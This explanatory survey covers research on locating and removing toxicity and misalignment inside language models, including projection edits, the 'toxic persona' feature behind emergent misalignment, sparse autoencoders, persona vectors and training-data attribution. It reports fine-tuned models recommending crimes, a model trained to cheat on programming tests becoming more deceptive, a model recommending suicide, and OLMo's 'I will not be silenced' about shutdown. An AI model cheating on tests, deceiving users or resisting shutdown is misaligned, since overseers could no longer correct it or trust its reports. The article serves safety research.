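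Removing the wrong direction from a model can leave it unable to write coherent text. Uppaal and colleagues normally protect the average direction of harmless text, which represents common words and punctuation. When they skipped this step in GPT-2, the toxicity score fell from 48% to 10%, their best result by that measure alone, but perplexity roughly tripled and the model wrote nonsense. With the step included, toxicity fell to 27%, compared with 36% for DPO, which used four times as many training pairs.

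Duan and colleagues object that this layer-by-layer search mostly picks up noise in the early and late layers. In one late layer of Qwen3, the supposedly toxic direction promoted "Conference" and "Broadcasting". Their own method, GloSS, collects candidate directions from all the layers. It keeps those whose top words often appear on a list of bad words, and condenses them into one set of directions, v₁ to vᵣ, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. It then edits the MLP's output weights, W, using the same directions in every layer it changes:

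W(clean) = (I − P) W(original), where P = v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + … + vᵣvᵣᵀ

P extracts the part of a vector that lies in the toxic subspace. The identity matrix, I, leaves a vector unchanged, so I − P removes only the toxic part.

As an invented example, suppose vectors have two numbers instead of thousands, the toxic direction is (0.6, 0.8), and a neuron's value vector is (2, 1). Their dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the toxic part of the value vector is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with the toxic direction is zero. The neuron can no longer push the state along that direction, whether its activation is positive or negative. The edit therefore solves the problem of reversed vectors without retraining.

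The researchers compared GloSS with six alternatives. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-8B on two sets of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts and the multilingual PolygloToxicityPrompts. Lower scores are better, except for fluency. In Self-Examination, the model checks its own answers for harm.

| Method | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity, PolygloToxicityPrompts | Perplexity | Fluency |
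|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.452 | 0.614 | 10.60 | 5.414 |
| DPO | 0.392 | 0.376 | 11.28 | 5.406 |
| ProFS | 0.317 | 0.388 | 12.47 | 5.246 |
| Self-Examination | 0.243 | 0.142 | 10.62 | 5.414 |
| GloSS | 0.253 | 0.134 | 11.38 | 5.351 |

In this model and three others of similar size, GloSS reduced toxicity more than any of the other methods that change the weights. Self-Examination did about as well, was slightly better in two of the eight comparisons, and left perplexity and fluency almost unchanged. A company that only wants fewer insults might reasonably prefer Self-Examination, although the extra check takes computing time for every answer. GloSS did more damage in some other models, such as Gemma2-9B, where fluency fell from 5.401 to 4.938.

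A control experiment gives good evidence that GloSS finds directions connected with toxicity. When the researchers removed a random subspace of the same size from Qwen3-8B, toxicity stayed at 0.462 and perplexity rose to 13.83. So GloSS's reduction in toxicity did not come from general damage to the model.

However, the tests of general ability were narrow. Perplexity and fluency do not show whether an edited model can still reason, or discuss racist abuse with someone who has experienced it. Uppaal and colleagues went a little further and ran ProFS models through seven standard tests of language understanding and reasoning, where Mistral's average fell only from 64.2 to 63.6. The bad-word list also favours directions that promote explicit abuse, so GloSS may leave much implied hate in place. Duan and colleagues note that another measure of toxicity could replace the list.

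They also claim that the toxic subspace is global, meaning that all layers share it. As part of their evidence, they added a large multiple of a middle layer's toxic direction to the state in an early or late layer, and the top words became swear words. This is weak support, because adding a large enough multiple would promote those words whether or not the layer normally uses the direction.

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, conclude instead that no single shared direction can represent toxicity throughout Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a separate probe in each of several layers, and most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. This result may still be compatible with a shared subspace, which can contain several directions. The methods also differ, since a probe detects toxicity in text given to the model, while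 GloSS selects directions by the words they promote. Still, given the disagreement, the claim that the subspace is global is not yet established.

Both studies found that repairing one location is not enough. Atil and colleagues fine-tuned models to suppress the toxic direction in chosen layers. Changing one or two layers of Llama had little effect, while changing three or more generally worked better.

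### Locating, explaining and removing

A developer who says "we found the neurons that cause insults and removed them" is claiming that the neurons affect insults, that they account for the insults the model actually produces, and that removing them took away the model's ability to produce insults. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

Changing a component and watching the output can show that the component affects toxicity, but not that it is the source, because interventions in many parts of a model can evidently make it less abusive. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduced toxicity without intervening on the MLP neurons. It steered 36 attention heads in Llama-3-8B, chosen with a statistical estimate of how necessary and sufficient each one is for toxic text. Two people rated samples of the output without knowing which version had written each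 text, and the average toxicity rating fell from 0.240 to 0.184, a difference of three or four texts in every 60. Stronger steering of more heads brought the automatic toxicity score close to zero, but the text became barely coherent.

To explain a behaviour, researchers must estimate how much each part of the model contributes to it. The toxic vectors in GPT-2 do promote insults, but patching them reproduced less than a quarter of DPO's effect. An explanation can also be fairly complete but involve too many parts for a developer to make a small repair, as with the hundreds of thousands of neurons in Llama.

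Even correctly locating the source of toxic language may not show a developer where to edit the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this for facts. The success of an edit was "essentially unrelated" to where a standard tracing method located the fact. Models may handle insults differently from facts, but developers should still test an edit rather than assume it works because it targets the right layer.

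The hardest claim to establish is that a model has lost the ability to produce toxic language, because low toxicity scores can also mean that it still has the ability but rarely uses it, as DPO shows most clearly. GloSS goes further by changing what the MLP can add to the state, but it doesn't edit the attention heads, which add to the same state and could still push it in a toxic direction. The edited models also still averaged between 0.21 and 0.25 on RealToxicityPrompts. To show that the ability is gone, a developer would have to try hard to bring it back and fail.

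## Can developers find what turns a whole model harmful?

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one subject can make it harmful on many others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment ("misalignment" is behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended). Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. Such a model starts to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48.

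The broad misalignment seems to have depended on the intention that the examples implied, as well as on the insecure code itself. Most of it disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. A toxicity filter would probably not prevent this misalignment, because insecure code contains no insults or threats to remove.

### Spoiling GPT-4o on purpose

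In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first had to produce the fault reliably, so they chose eight domains besides code, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write 6,000 user queries for each. For every query, GPT-4o also wrote a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

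They tested the copies with 44 prompts, such as a request for hangover remedies or a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and the correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones.

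OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the study for general readers, compares two models' answers to a user who asked for ten ways to make money quickly. The original GPT-4o began with freelance work. The copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for wrong answers but gave it no examples of them. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than thousands of written answers, so they suspected that the training was drawing on something already present in the model. Consistent with this, some of the model's reasoning after training mentioned a "bad boy persona".

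### How a sparse autoencoder works

To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features. Here, the activations are the running state that the model's layers add to. A single number in this state rarely corresponds to one concept, because a model can represent many more concepts than the state has numbers. A sparse autoencoder therefore learns a much larger set of directions and describes each state as a sum of a few of them:

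x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here x is the state for one fragment of text, b is a fixed offset, each d is the direction of one feature, and each z is that feature's activation. Training adjusts the directions until the sum reproduces x as closely as possible. The autoencoder for GPT-4o had about 2.1 million features but could use only 64 of them for any one fragment. It is called "sparse" because of this limit, which is meant to make each feature specific enough for a person to interpret.

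A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples, unlike the probe that Lee and colleagues trained, so it could help a developer who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model. But researchers have to name the features it finds, based on the texts that activate each feature most strongly and the words it promotes. A name such as "sarcasm" is therefore an interpretation and may be wrong.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

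Wang and colleagues ran the 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They averaged each feature's activation over all the text except the system prompt, then subtracted the average before fine-tuning from the average after. They averaged these differences over nine misaligned models, ranked the features by the result, and kept the top 1,000.

A feature may become more active without causing bad behaviour, so the researchers tested each of the 1,000 features for a causal effect. They steered the original GPT-4o by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the state at every fragment. For the most promising features, they then adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and selected the ten that most increased misalignment. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models reduced misalignment.

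Each feature's number is its rank in the first step, by how much it increased. The strongest of the ten in the steering test was #10, so nine features had increased more but had weaker effects. Another of the ten was #573. Ranking features by how much they change is therefore only a rough way to find causes, and a developer who examined just the top few would have missed most of the ten.

### The toxic persona feature

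Feature #10, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. For example, it activates on a transcript of German airmen in the Second World War joking about their attacks. In chat data, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that tell the model to play a character without limits. Steering GPT-4o with this feature makes it answer like a comically evil villain.

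Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Steering with a sarcasm feature produced factual errors, while steering with the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and their "sarcasm in fiction" feature was more active.

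The researchers think GPT-4o learned many personas from its original training text, including unpleasant ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a persona that would give such advice, because this makes the training answers more probable. It also makes the persona's other behaviour more likely, so a model trained to give bad advice about cars also recommends bank robbery.

Steering experiments support this account but do not show that it is complete. Subtracting the toxic persona feature almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but OpenAI acknowledges that it did not do so in the model trained on bad legal advice. Other features, or changes that the autoencoder does not capture, presumably contribute to misalignment in the legal-advice model.

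Later work on open models found much the same pattern. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested 126 hand-picked features in four models with 7 to 27 billion weights, and 25 of the features caused misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. They also steered three of the models with 50 features each, chosen at random from those that had become more active after the bad fine-tuning. These almost never caused coherent misalignment, which is good evidence that the hand-picked features matter and that steering doesn't simply break the model. As in GPT-4o, a large change in a feature's activation did not predict a strong effect.

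### Early warning and repair

A developer who knows about the toxic persona feature can watch it during later fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested this with sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad ones in different proportions. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. The feature was already clearly more active with 5% bad answers, when the misalignment score was still zero.

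The warning is "early" in that it takes less bad data to trigger. The experiment compared finished models, so it does not show how much notice a developer would get during a single training run. It is also debatable whether an alarm about a model that passes the behavioural test is a warning or a false alarm.

Another experiment suggests that greater activity in the toxic persona feature can be a real warning. The researchers trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests, for example by skipping the tests or writing in the expected answers. This model scored zero on the 44 prompts, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model that hadn't learned to cheat. In further tests, the cheating model was also more deceptive. For example, it more often gave confident answers to questions that required a tool it did not have.

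The model trained on insecure code was surprisingly easy to repair. When researchers fine-tuned it on secure code, misalignment fell to zero after 120 examples, according to OpenAI. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead reduced misalignment to 0.5% after slightly more training. But in a broader test, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal even after 180 training steps of four examples each. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on another subject mainly suppresses the spread of the fault.

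This repair did not use the toxic persona feature. A developer who had noticed the bad answers could have tried some good examples without looking inside the model. In this case, the explanation was more useful for detecting the problem than for fixing it.

The same repair can be less effective on other models. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) tested it on a model that handles both images and text. A round of fine-tuning on harmless responses reduced misalignment more than steering did, but the remaining misalignment score of 40.79 was substantial.

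### Finding a cause with only one model

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning requires a closely related version without the fault. A company that notices a fault in its chatbot may not have one. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, December 2025) describes a method that needs only the faulty model.

The method estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. In principle, a developer could reset one feature to its usual level, run the model again and measure how much less probable the answer became. Doing this for two million features would take too long. Attribution uses the gradient to approximate all the results. For one feature at one fragment of the prompt, the attribution is

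δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

- a is the model's activations at that fragment, taken from a middle layer.
- ā is the average activations over a large collection of prompts.
- d is the feature's direction.
- g is the gradient of the answer's log-loss with respect to a. The log-loss is minus the logarithm of the answer's probability, so a less probable answer has a higher log-loss.

The first dot product, g·d, gives the rate at which the log-loss changes as the feature gets stronger. The second measures how far the feature is above its usual level. Suppose that g·d = −0.4, a·d = 3 and ā·d = 0.5. Then

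δ = −(−0.4) × (3 − 0.5) = 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0

Removing the feature by resetting it to its average should therefore raise the answer's log-loss by about 1. With natural logarithms, the answer would then be about 37% as probable as before.

A feature scores high only if it has both a strong influence and an unusual level. If a·d had been 0.5, the attribution would have been zero, however steep the gradient. Attribution is meant to find the features that produced an answer, whereas a gradient alone identifies any that could. The estimate is poor when the gradient changes a lot between the current level and the average. Integrated Gradients addresses the same problem for highlighted words.

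A feature may also support any answer to a prompt, harmful or not. The researchers therefore sampled the model repeatedly until they had a bad and a good answer to the same prompt, then subtracted the good answer's attribution from the bad answer's. If g·d for the good answer in the example were 0.1, its attribution would be −0.25 and the difference would be 1.25. They averaged these differences over all pairs, kept the 100 highest-scoring features, and checked each by steering.

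The first case study examined a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers. Many of the top features promoted words such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". The second used 148 pairs to examine a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. A similar fault led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025. In both studies, attribution found more features that could steer the behaviour than the before-and-after comparison did, and the features it found had a larger average effect.

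The same feature ranked first in both studies. It responds to long, emotional political arguments and promotes words such as "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil", so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Steering well-behaved models with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, the largest effect of any feature they tested on each behaviour.

Surprisingly, one feature can make a model both hostile and too agreeable. This may be because both faults involve exaggerated, emphatic language, but the researchers leave the question open. A developer who treated the two faults as unrelated might overlook a common cause. However, the result comes from only two models, and steering doesn't measure how much the feature contributed to the original faults.

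### Preventing the shift during training

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, describes another way to monitor such shifts, and a way to prevent them. It doesn't require a sparse autoencoder. A researcher chooses a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and collects pairs of responses to the same prompts, one with the trait and one without. *SYNC* (2026), which uses the same method, explains that averaging the difference in activations over the pairs cancels what the responses have in common and leaves the direction of the trait. A developer can then monitor the trait by taking the dot product of this direction with the model's activations and watching for an increase.

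To prevent the shift, the developer adds the vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Adding a bad trait in this way can help prevent it because fine-tuning changes the weights in whatever way makes the training answers more probable. If the added vector already makes those answers more probable, the weights change less.

Preventative steering is only partly effective. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested it on three open models with two traits, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). After fine-tuning without the vector, the models scored between 89% and 100% for these traits. With the strongest preventative steering, they scored between 28% and 95%.

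The method also affected behaviour it wasn't aimed at. In a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests, steering against hallucination lowered the success rate of those requests from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Much of this drop may come from reversing damage done by the hallucination training data, which seems to have weakened refusals. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects, and in Llama it raised the success rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. General knowledge scores hardly changed, so a company that checked only those would have missed these changes. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the small differences are uncertain.

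A more drastic method is to stop the model from representing the persona at all during fine-tuning. Nadaf compared the activations of a model with 14 billion weights under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The words of the response were identical, so the difference in activations reflected the speaker's description. This gave a small set of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout training on bad advice cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%.

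However, the model no longer gave the bad advice it was being trained to give. That loss is harmless in itself, but the method may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, which it would need to write a convincing villain. Nadaf did not test whether the method had this effect.

Timing also mattered. Removing the same directions from the activations after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, and three attempts to edit them out of the weights failed. Injecting the persona into one edited model brought the misalignment back, and the injection did not need to be any stronger than in the unedited model. Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which subtracting a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, so a developer can have the right direction and still make the model worse. Training probably compensated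 for the subtraction, which is the reverse of how preventative steering works.

### Do simpler methods work as well?

Training a sparse autoencoder on a large model takes a lot of computing power, so it should offer something that less demanding methods do not. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 500 concepts in two versions of Google's Gemma 2. The steering test measured how well each method could make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary requests. Another model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance and use of the concept, and a low rating on any of these sharply lowered the overall score. The detection test measured how well each method could recognise texts that contained the concept.

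| Method | Steering, 0 to 2 | Detection, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.615 | Not tested |
| Difference in average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |

The third method is similar to the one used to create persona vectors, and it beat sparse autoencoders on both tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute the autoencoders' weaker results partly to poor automatic labels for their features. When they used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the autoencoders' detection score rose to 0.917, but steering didn't improve.

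In a May 2026 reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the topic tags that users had put on online forum posts. With these labels, steering by sparse autoencoder did about as well as the fine-tuning result in the table, but still worse than prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels. They describe feature steering as a kind of controlled damage that is less useful in a product than in research, where it can confirm what a feature does.

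Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a more negative conclusion in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks that were not in the detectors' training data. Simple linear probes were nearly perfect. No single feature from a sparse autoencoder could fit even the training examples. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they worked less well on the new jailbreaks than the probes did. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that by December the team had turned from trying to understand models completely to work it could test on concrete safety tasks.

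Smith and colleagues still expect the tool to help with unexplained failures. It helped them notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, which a detector could have used to tell them apart. But even for this kind of problem, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues got similar results with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

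The features an autoencoder finds may not be real. Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside GPT-4o, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of those features, although they reproduced most of the variation in the data. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, and steering tests are essential.

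These results favour the simpler methods when the fault is already known. A developer who wants to detect harmful requests should probably train a probe, and one who wants a politer chatbot should first try a better prompt. But neither method explains why a model became harmful. Wang and colleagues report that the autoencoder helped them quickly form specific hypotheses to test, and that they made faster progress with it than with simpler ways of analysing activations. This supports using it early in an investigation, before anyone knows which trait to look for.

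### Faults that nobody planted

Most of these experiments used models that researchers had deliberately made harmful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this made their task easier. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that triggered it and a grader to detect it, and could compare the model before and after brief training. A company investigating a real complaint might have none of these. Wang and colleagues also ranked the features without the 44 prompts, using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, but the steering test that followed depended on knowing what to look for.

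The toxic persona feature may also miss faults that arise more naturally. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers and code written by people, including wrong solutions and insecure code, some models gave harmful answers, but these models were often incoherent and the feature was barely active in them. The coherent models showed less than 1% misalignment. Vetter and colleagues likewise found that human-written text did not reliably cause coherent misalignment. These results are reassuring about ordinary data, but they also show that the feature has detected misalignment mainly in models trained on deliberately wrong examples written by a language model.

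Wang and colleagues did find one serious fault that nobody had planted, in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained for internal use to answer every request without refusing. About 7% of its answers to the 44 prompts were misaligned. In around half of those, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked how to deal with an ordinary problem in their life. The researchers discovered this behaviour by grading the model's answers.

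## Can a harmful output be traced to the training data?

A model's toxic directions and personas come from its training, so a developer might want to find the training examples that produced them. Researchers call this training-data attribution. Searching for training texts that resemble the harmful output is a different task, because those texts may not have made the output more likely, and texts that did may look nothing like it.

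### Searching for matching text

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes all the training data for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches this data for passages from a model's answer. For the largest model covered, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion fragments of text.

The tool starts at each position in the answer and finds the longest run of words that appears verbatim in the data. A sorted index makes this fast, as alphabetical order does in a dictionary. The tool keeps long runs that contain uncommon words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary matches the whole conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

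OLMoTrace can show a user that a seemingly original phrase came from a piece of fan fiction, or that a factual claim appears on an unreliable website. It would be less helpful with Yuanbao's "Get lost", because the phrase is so common that finding ten documents containing it would explain very little. Liu and colleagues warn that users should not interpret the matching documents as causes of the output.

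Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variable names had changed. OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of seven fragments but failed to trace those with more than 15, because each new name interrupted the match. Changing the victim's name in an abusive passage would probably cause the same problem.

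Even a perfect match in the training data may have had no effect on the model. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) added copies of mathematics test problems to web text and fine-tuned small models on it. A method based on text similarity found 89.8% of the copies for problems the models had memorised and 94.2% for problems they hadn't. Finding a copy was therefore no evidence that the model had learned from it.

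### Measuring influence with gradients

Researchers can estimate influence using the gradient of a text's log-loss with respect to the model's weights. This gradient shows how quickly the text becomes less probable as each weight increases. Training on the text moves the weights in the direction opposite to this gradient, which makes the text more probable, along with other texts whose gradients point in a similar direction.

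As an invented example, imagine a model with only two weights. The harmful output "Get lost" has the gradient (1, 2). One training example, an insult from a forum, has the gradient (2, 1), and another, a polite answer, has (−1, 0). The dot products with the harmful output are

- forum insult: 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4
- polite answer: 1 × (−1) + 2 × 0 = −1

Training on the forum insult made the harmful output, "Get lost", more likely, and training on the polite answer made it less likely. If each training step moves the weights by 0.01 times the gradient, one step on the insult lowers the output's log-loss by about 0.04, which makes it about 4% more probable. One step on the polite answer makes it about 1% less probable.

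This calculation ignores the rest of the training data, which may hold a weight in place. Influence functions, which come from statistics, take this into account. They estimate how the output's log-loss would change if a developer removed one example and trained the model again:

influence = g(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example)

Each g is a gradient, and H is the Hessian, a table describing the curvature of the average training loss with respect to the weights. If the curvature is high along one weight, a single example can't move that weight far. Suppose the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, and the weights don't interact. The forum insult's score then falls to 1 × 2 ÷ 4 + 2 × 1 ÷ 1 = 2.5, and the polite answer's score shrinks to −0.25.

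The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that makes 49 quintillion entries, too many to store or invert. The method also needs a gradient for every training example, with one entry per weight. Researchers therefore compress the gradients and approximate the Hessian. The formula is also only approximate for language models. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026, *Under the Influence*).

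### Finding planted examples

Researchers often test attribution by hiding harmful examples in a fine-tuning set and checking whether a method finds them.

Harmful text is hard to trace partly because it consists largely of harmless words. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* describes a method that starts from a few known unsafe texts and ranks the training data by similarity to them, using the model's activations or gradients. Common words and harmless facts also affect the activations and gradients, so two texts can seem similar because both are fluent English. The method reduces this "noise" before comparing them. In tests on jailbreaks and gender bias, it improved on other attribution methods and outperformed leading detectors, most of which were moderation classifiers.

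In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report almost perfect results with a related method, RepT. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on a mix of 250 harmful examples and 4,750 clean ones. These models gave harmful answers to at least 99% of 1,000 new harmful prompts, compared with between 0.5% and 11% for models fine-tuned only on clean data.

RepT describes each example by the model's activations at the end of the prompt and a gradient that shows how those activations would have to change for the model to begin the answer. It then ranks the training examples by how closely their descriptions match that of a harmful test case. Depending on the model, 96.6% to 99.2% of the top 250 examples were planted ones. The best of six other methods reached 24% to 29%, and random guessing would give 5%. RepT took 22 minutes on a model with 7 billion weights,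 while a standard influence function took 20 hours.

However, the planted examples were harmful and the rest were ordinary instructions, so a method could do well by recognising harmful material without measuring its influence. Another test by Li and colleagues partly answers this objection. They added the letters "TY" to ordinary requests and changed the sentiment of the answers. RepT found more than 99% of these examples too, but a method could also recognise them by the added letters.

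*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, made the task harder by hiding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless chats. Another version also included safe look-alikes among the harmless data, such as refusals of toxic requests. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over several sets of unsafe examples. A score of 1 means every unsafe example ranked above every safe one, and random ranking would score about 0.01.

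| Method | What it uses | Harmless chats | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | A classifier trained to recognise harmful content | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Representation similarity | Activations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | Gradients, adjusted for the training procedure | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity | The direction of the gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient product | The dot product, as in the example with two weights | 0.371 | 0.234 |

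The top two methods, which Jiao and colleagues count as simple baselines rather than attribution methods, beat all the gradient methods. The look-alikes hardly affected WildGuard, but the other methods often confused a refusal with a compliant answer. A developer who cleaned a dataset with one of those other methods could delete examples that teach a model to refuse.

Gradients were more useful for tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training sentences, for example Microsoft with Google, so that wording alone no longer identified the relevant sentences. In Llama-3.2-1B, gradient similarity placed 58% of the relevant sentences in its top 50, compared with 55% for activation similarity and 24% for a keyword search.

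### From small fine-tuning sets to pretraining

Attribution is easier in these experiments because the data consists of only a few thousand examples, the harmful ones form a distinct group, and the researchers know which they are. Pretraining, a model's original training, has none of these advantages. A model probably learns an insult from thousands of forum threads, novels and news reports, each of which may have only a tiny influence.

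Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on pretraining. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion fragments of text, about one eight-hundredth of the data that OLMoTrace searches. They then trained matching models without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If only the model with the full data learned the pattern or fact, influence functions should rank the removed sentences as influential.

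For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential training sentences contained the same pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, while a simple keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. When a model trained on Wikipedia was asked about Paris as the capital of France, for example, the most influential sentences might mention only Paris. Such sentences made up 66% of the top ten for facts, and sentences that mentioned both names made up 19%.

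Sentences that mention only one name aren't necessarily errors, since they may have helped the model learn the fact. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also notes that the most influential passages don't always state the fact. This makes the results hard to use as evidence against a particular document. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken attributions could lead to "unwarranted blame".

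Dagli and colleagues tested attribution on somewhat larger models, with up to 1.38 billion weights. They compared the predicted effects of many subsets of the pretraining data with the measured effects. Their own method was the most accurate, but its correlation was only 0.17 in the largest model, on a scale where 1 would be perfect.

They also applied the method to OLMo-2-7B, which had written "I will not be silenced" to continue a sentence about humans trying to shut it down. The method ranked advice to federal contractors on preparing for a US government shutdown among the most influential texts. That text may have contributed to the output, or the method may have ranked it highly only because it contains the word "shutdown". Finding out which would require retraining the model.

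### A harmful habit that nobody planted

Attribution has worked better on a fault that arose by accident in fine-tuning. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, examined OLMo 2 7B before and after DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers. Before DPO, the model refused requests such as one for a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request but often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

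The researchers wrote prompts that triggered the fault and averaged the difference in activations between the harmful answers and the earlier refusals. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they then calculated the difference in activations between the preferred and the rejected answer. A pair ranked high if its difference pointed in the same direction as the average difference for the fault.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a crude or harmful request, such as one for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the rejected answer refused. Training on these pairs therefore rewarded the model for complying, often with requests with detailed instructions about tone and format.

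The researchers tested this explanation by changing the data and retraining the model. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the total, reduced harmful answers by 63% on 120 new prompts. Removing the same number of pairs ranked by a gradient method, or by a language model that judged toxicity, reduced harmful answers less, although both methods did better when the researchers removed only a few pairs. The Goodfire ranking cost about $30 in computing time once the researchers had built it, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the language model.

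Twenty language models had written the answers in the training data. Removing the data from the four worst models reduced harmful answers by 84%. This kind of result can help developers find the sources of bad data as well as individual bad examples.

This is stronger evidence than finding planted examples, because the fault was real and retraining confirmed the cause. But the researchers traced a general habit to tens of thousands of pairs, which is easier than tracing a single answer to a single document. They also had a copy of the model from just before the fault appeared, which an outside investigator would rarely have.

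### Does removing the data repair the model?

If many examples teach the same fault, removing the most influential ones may achieve little. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026). They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. Removing the most influential 20% of the examples lowered this to about 40%. Removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random 20% made hardly any difference.

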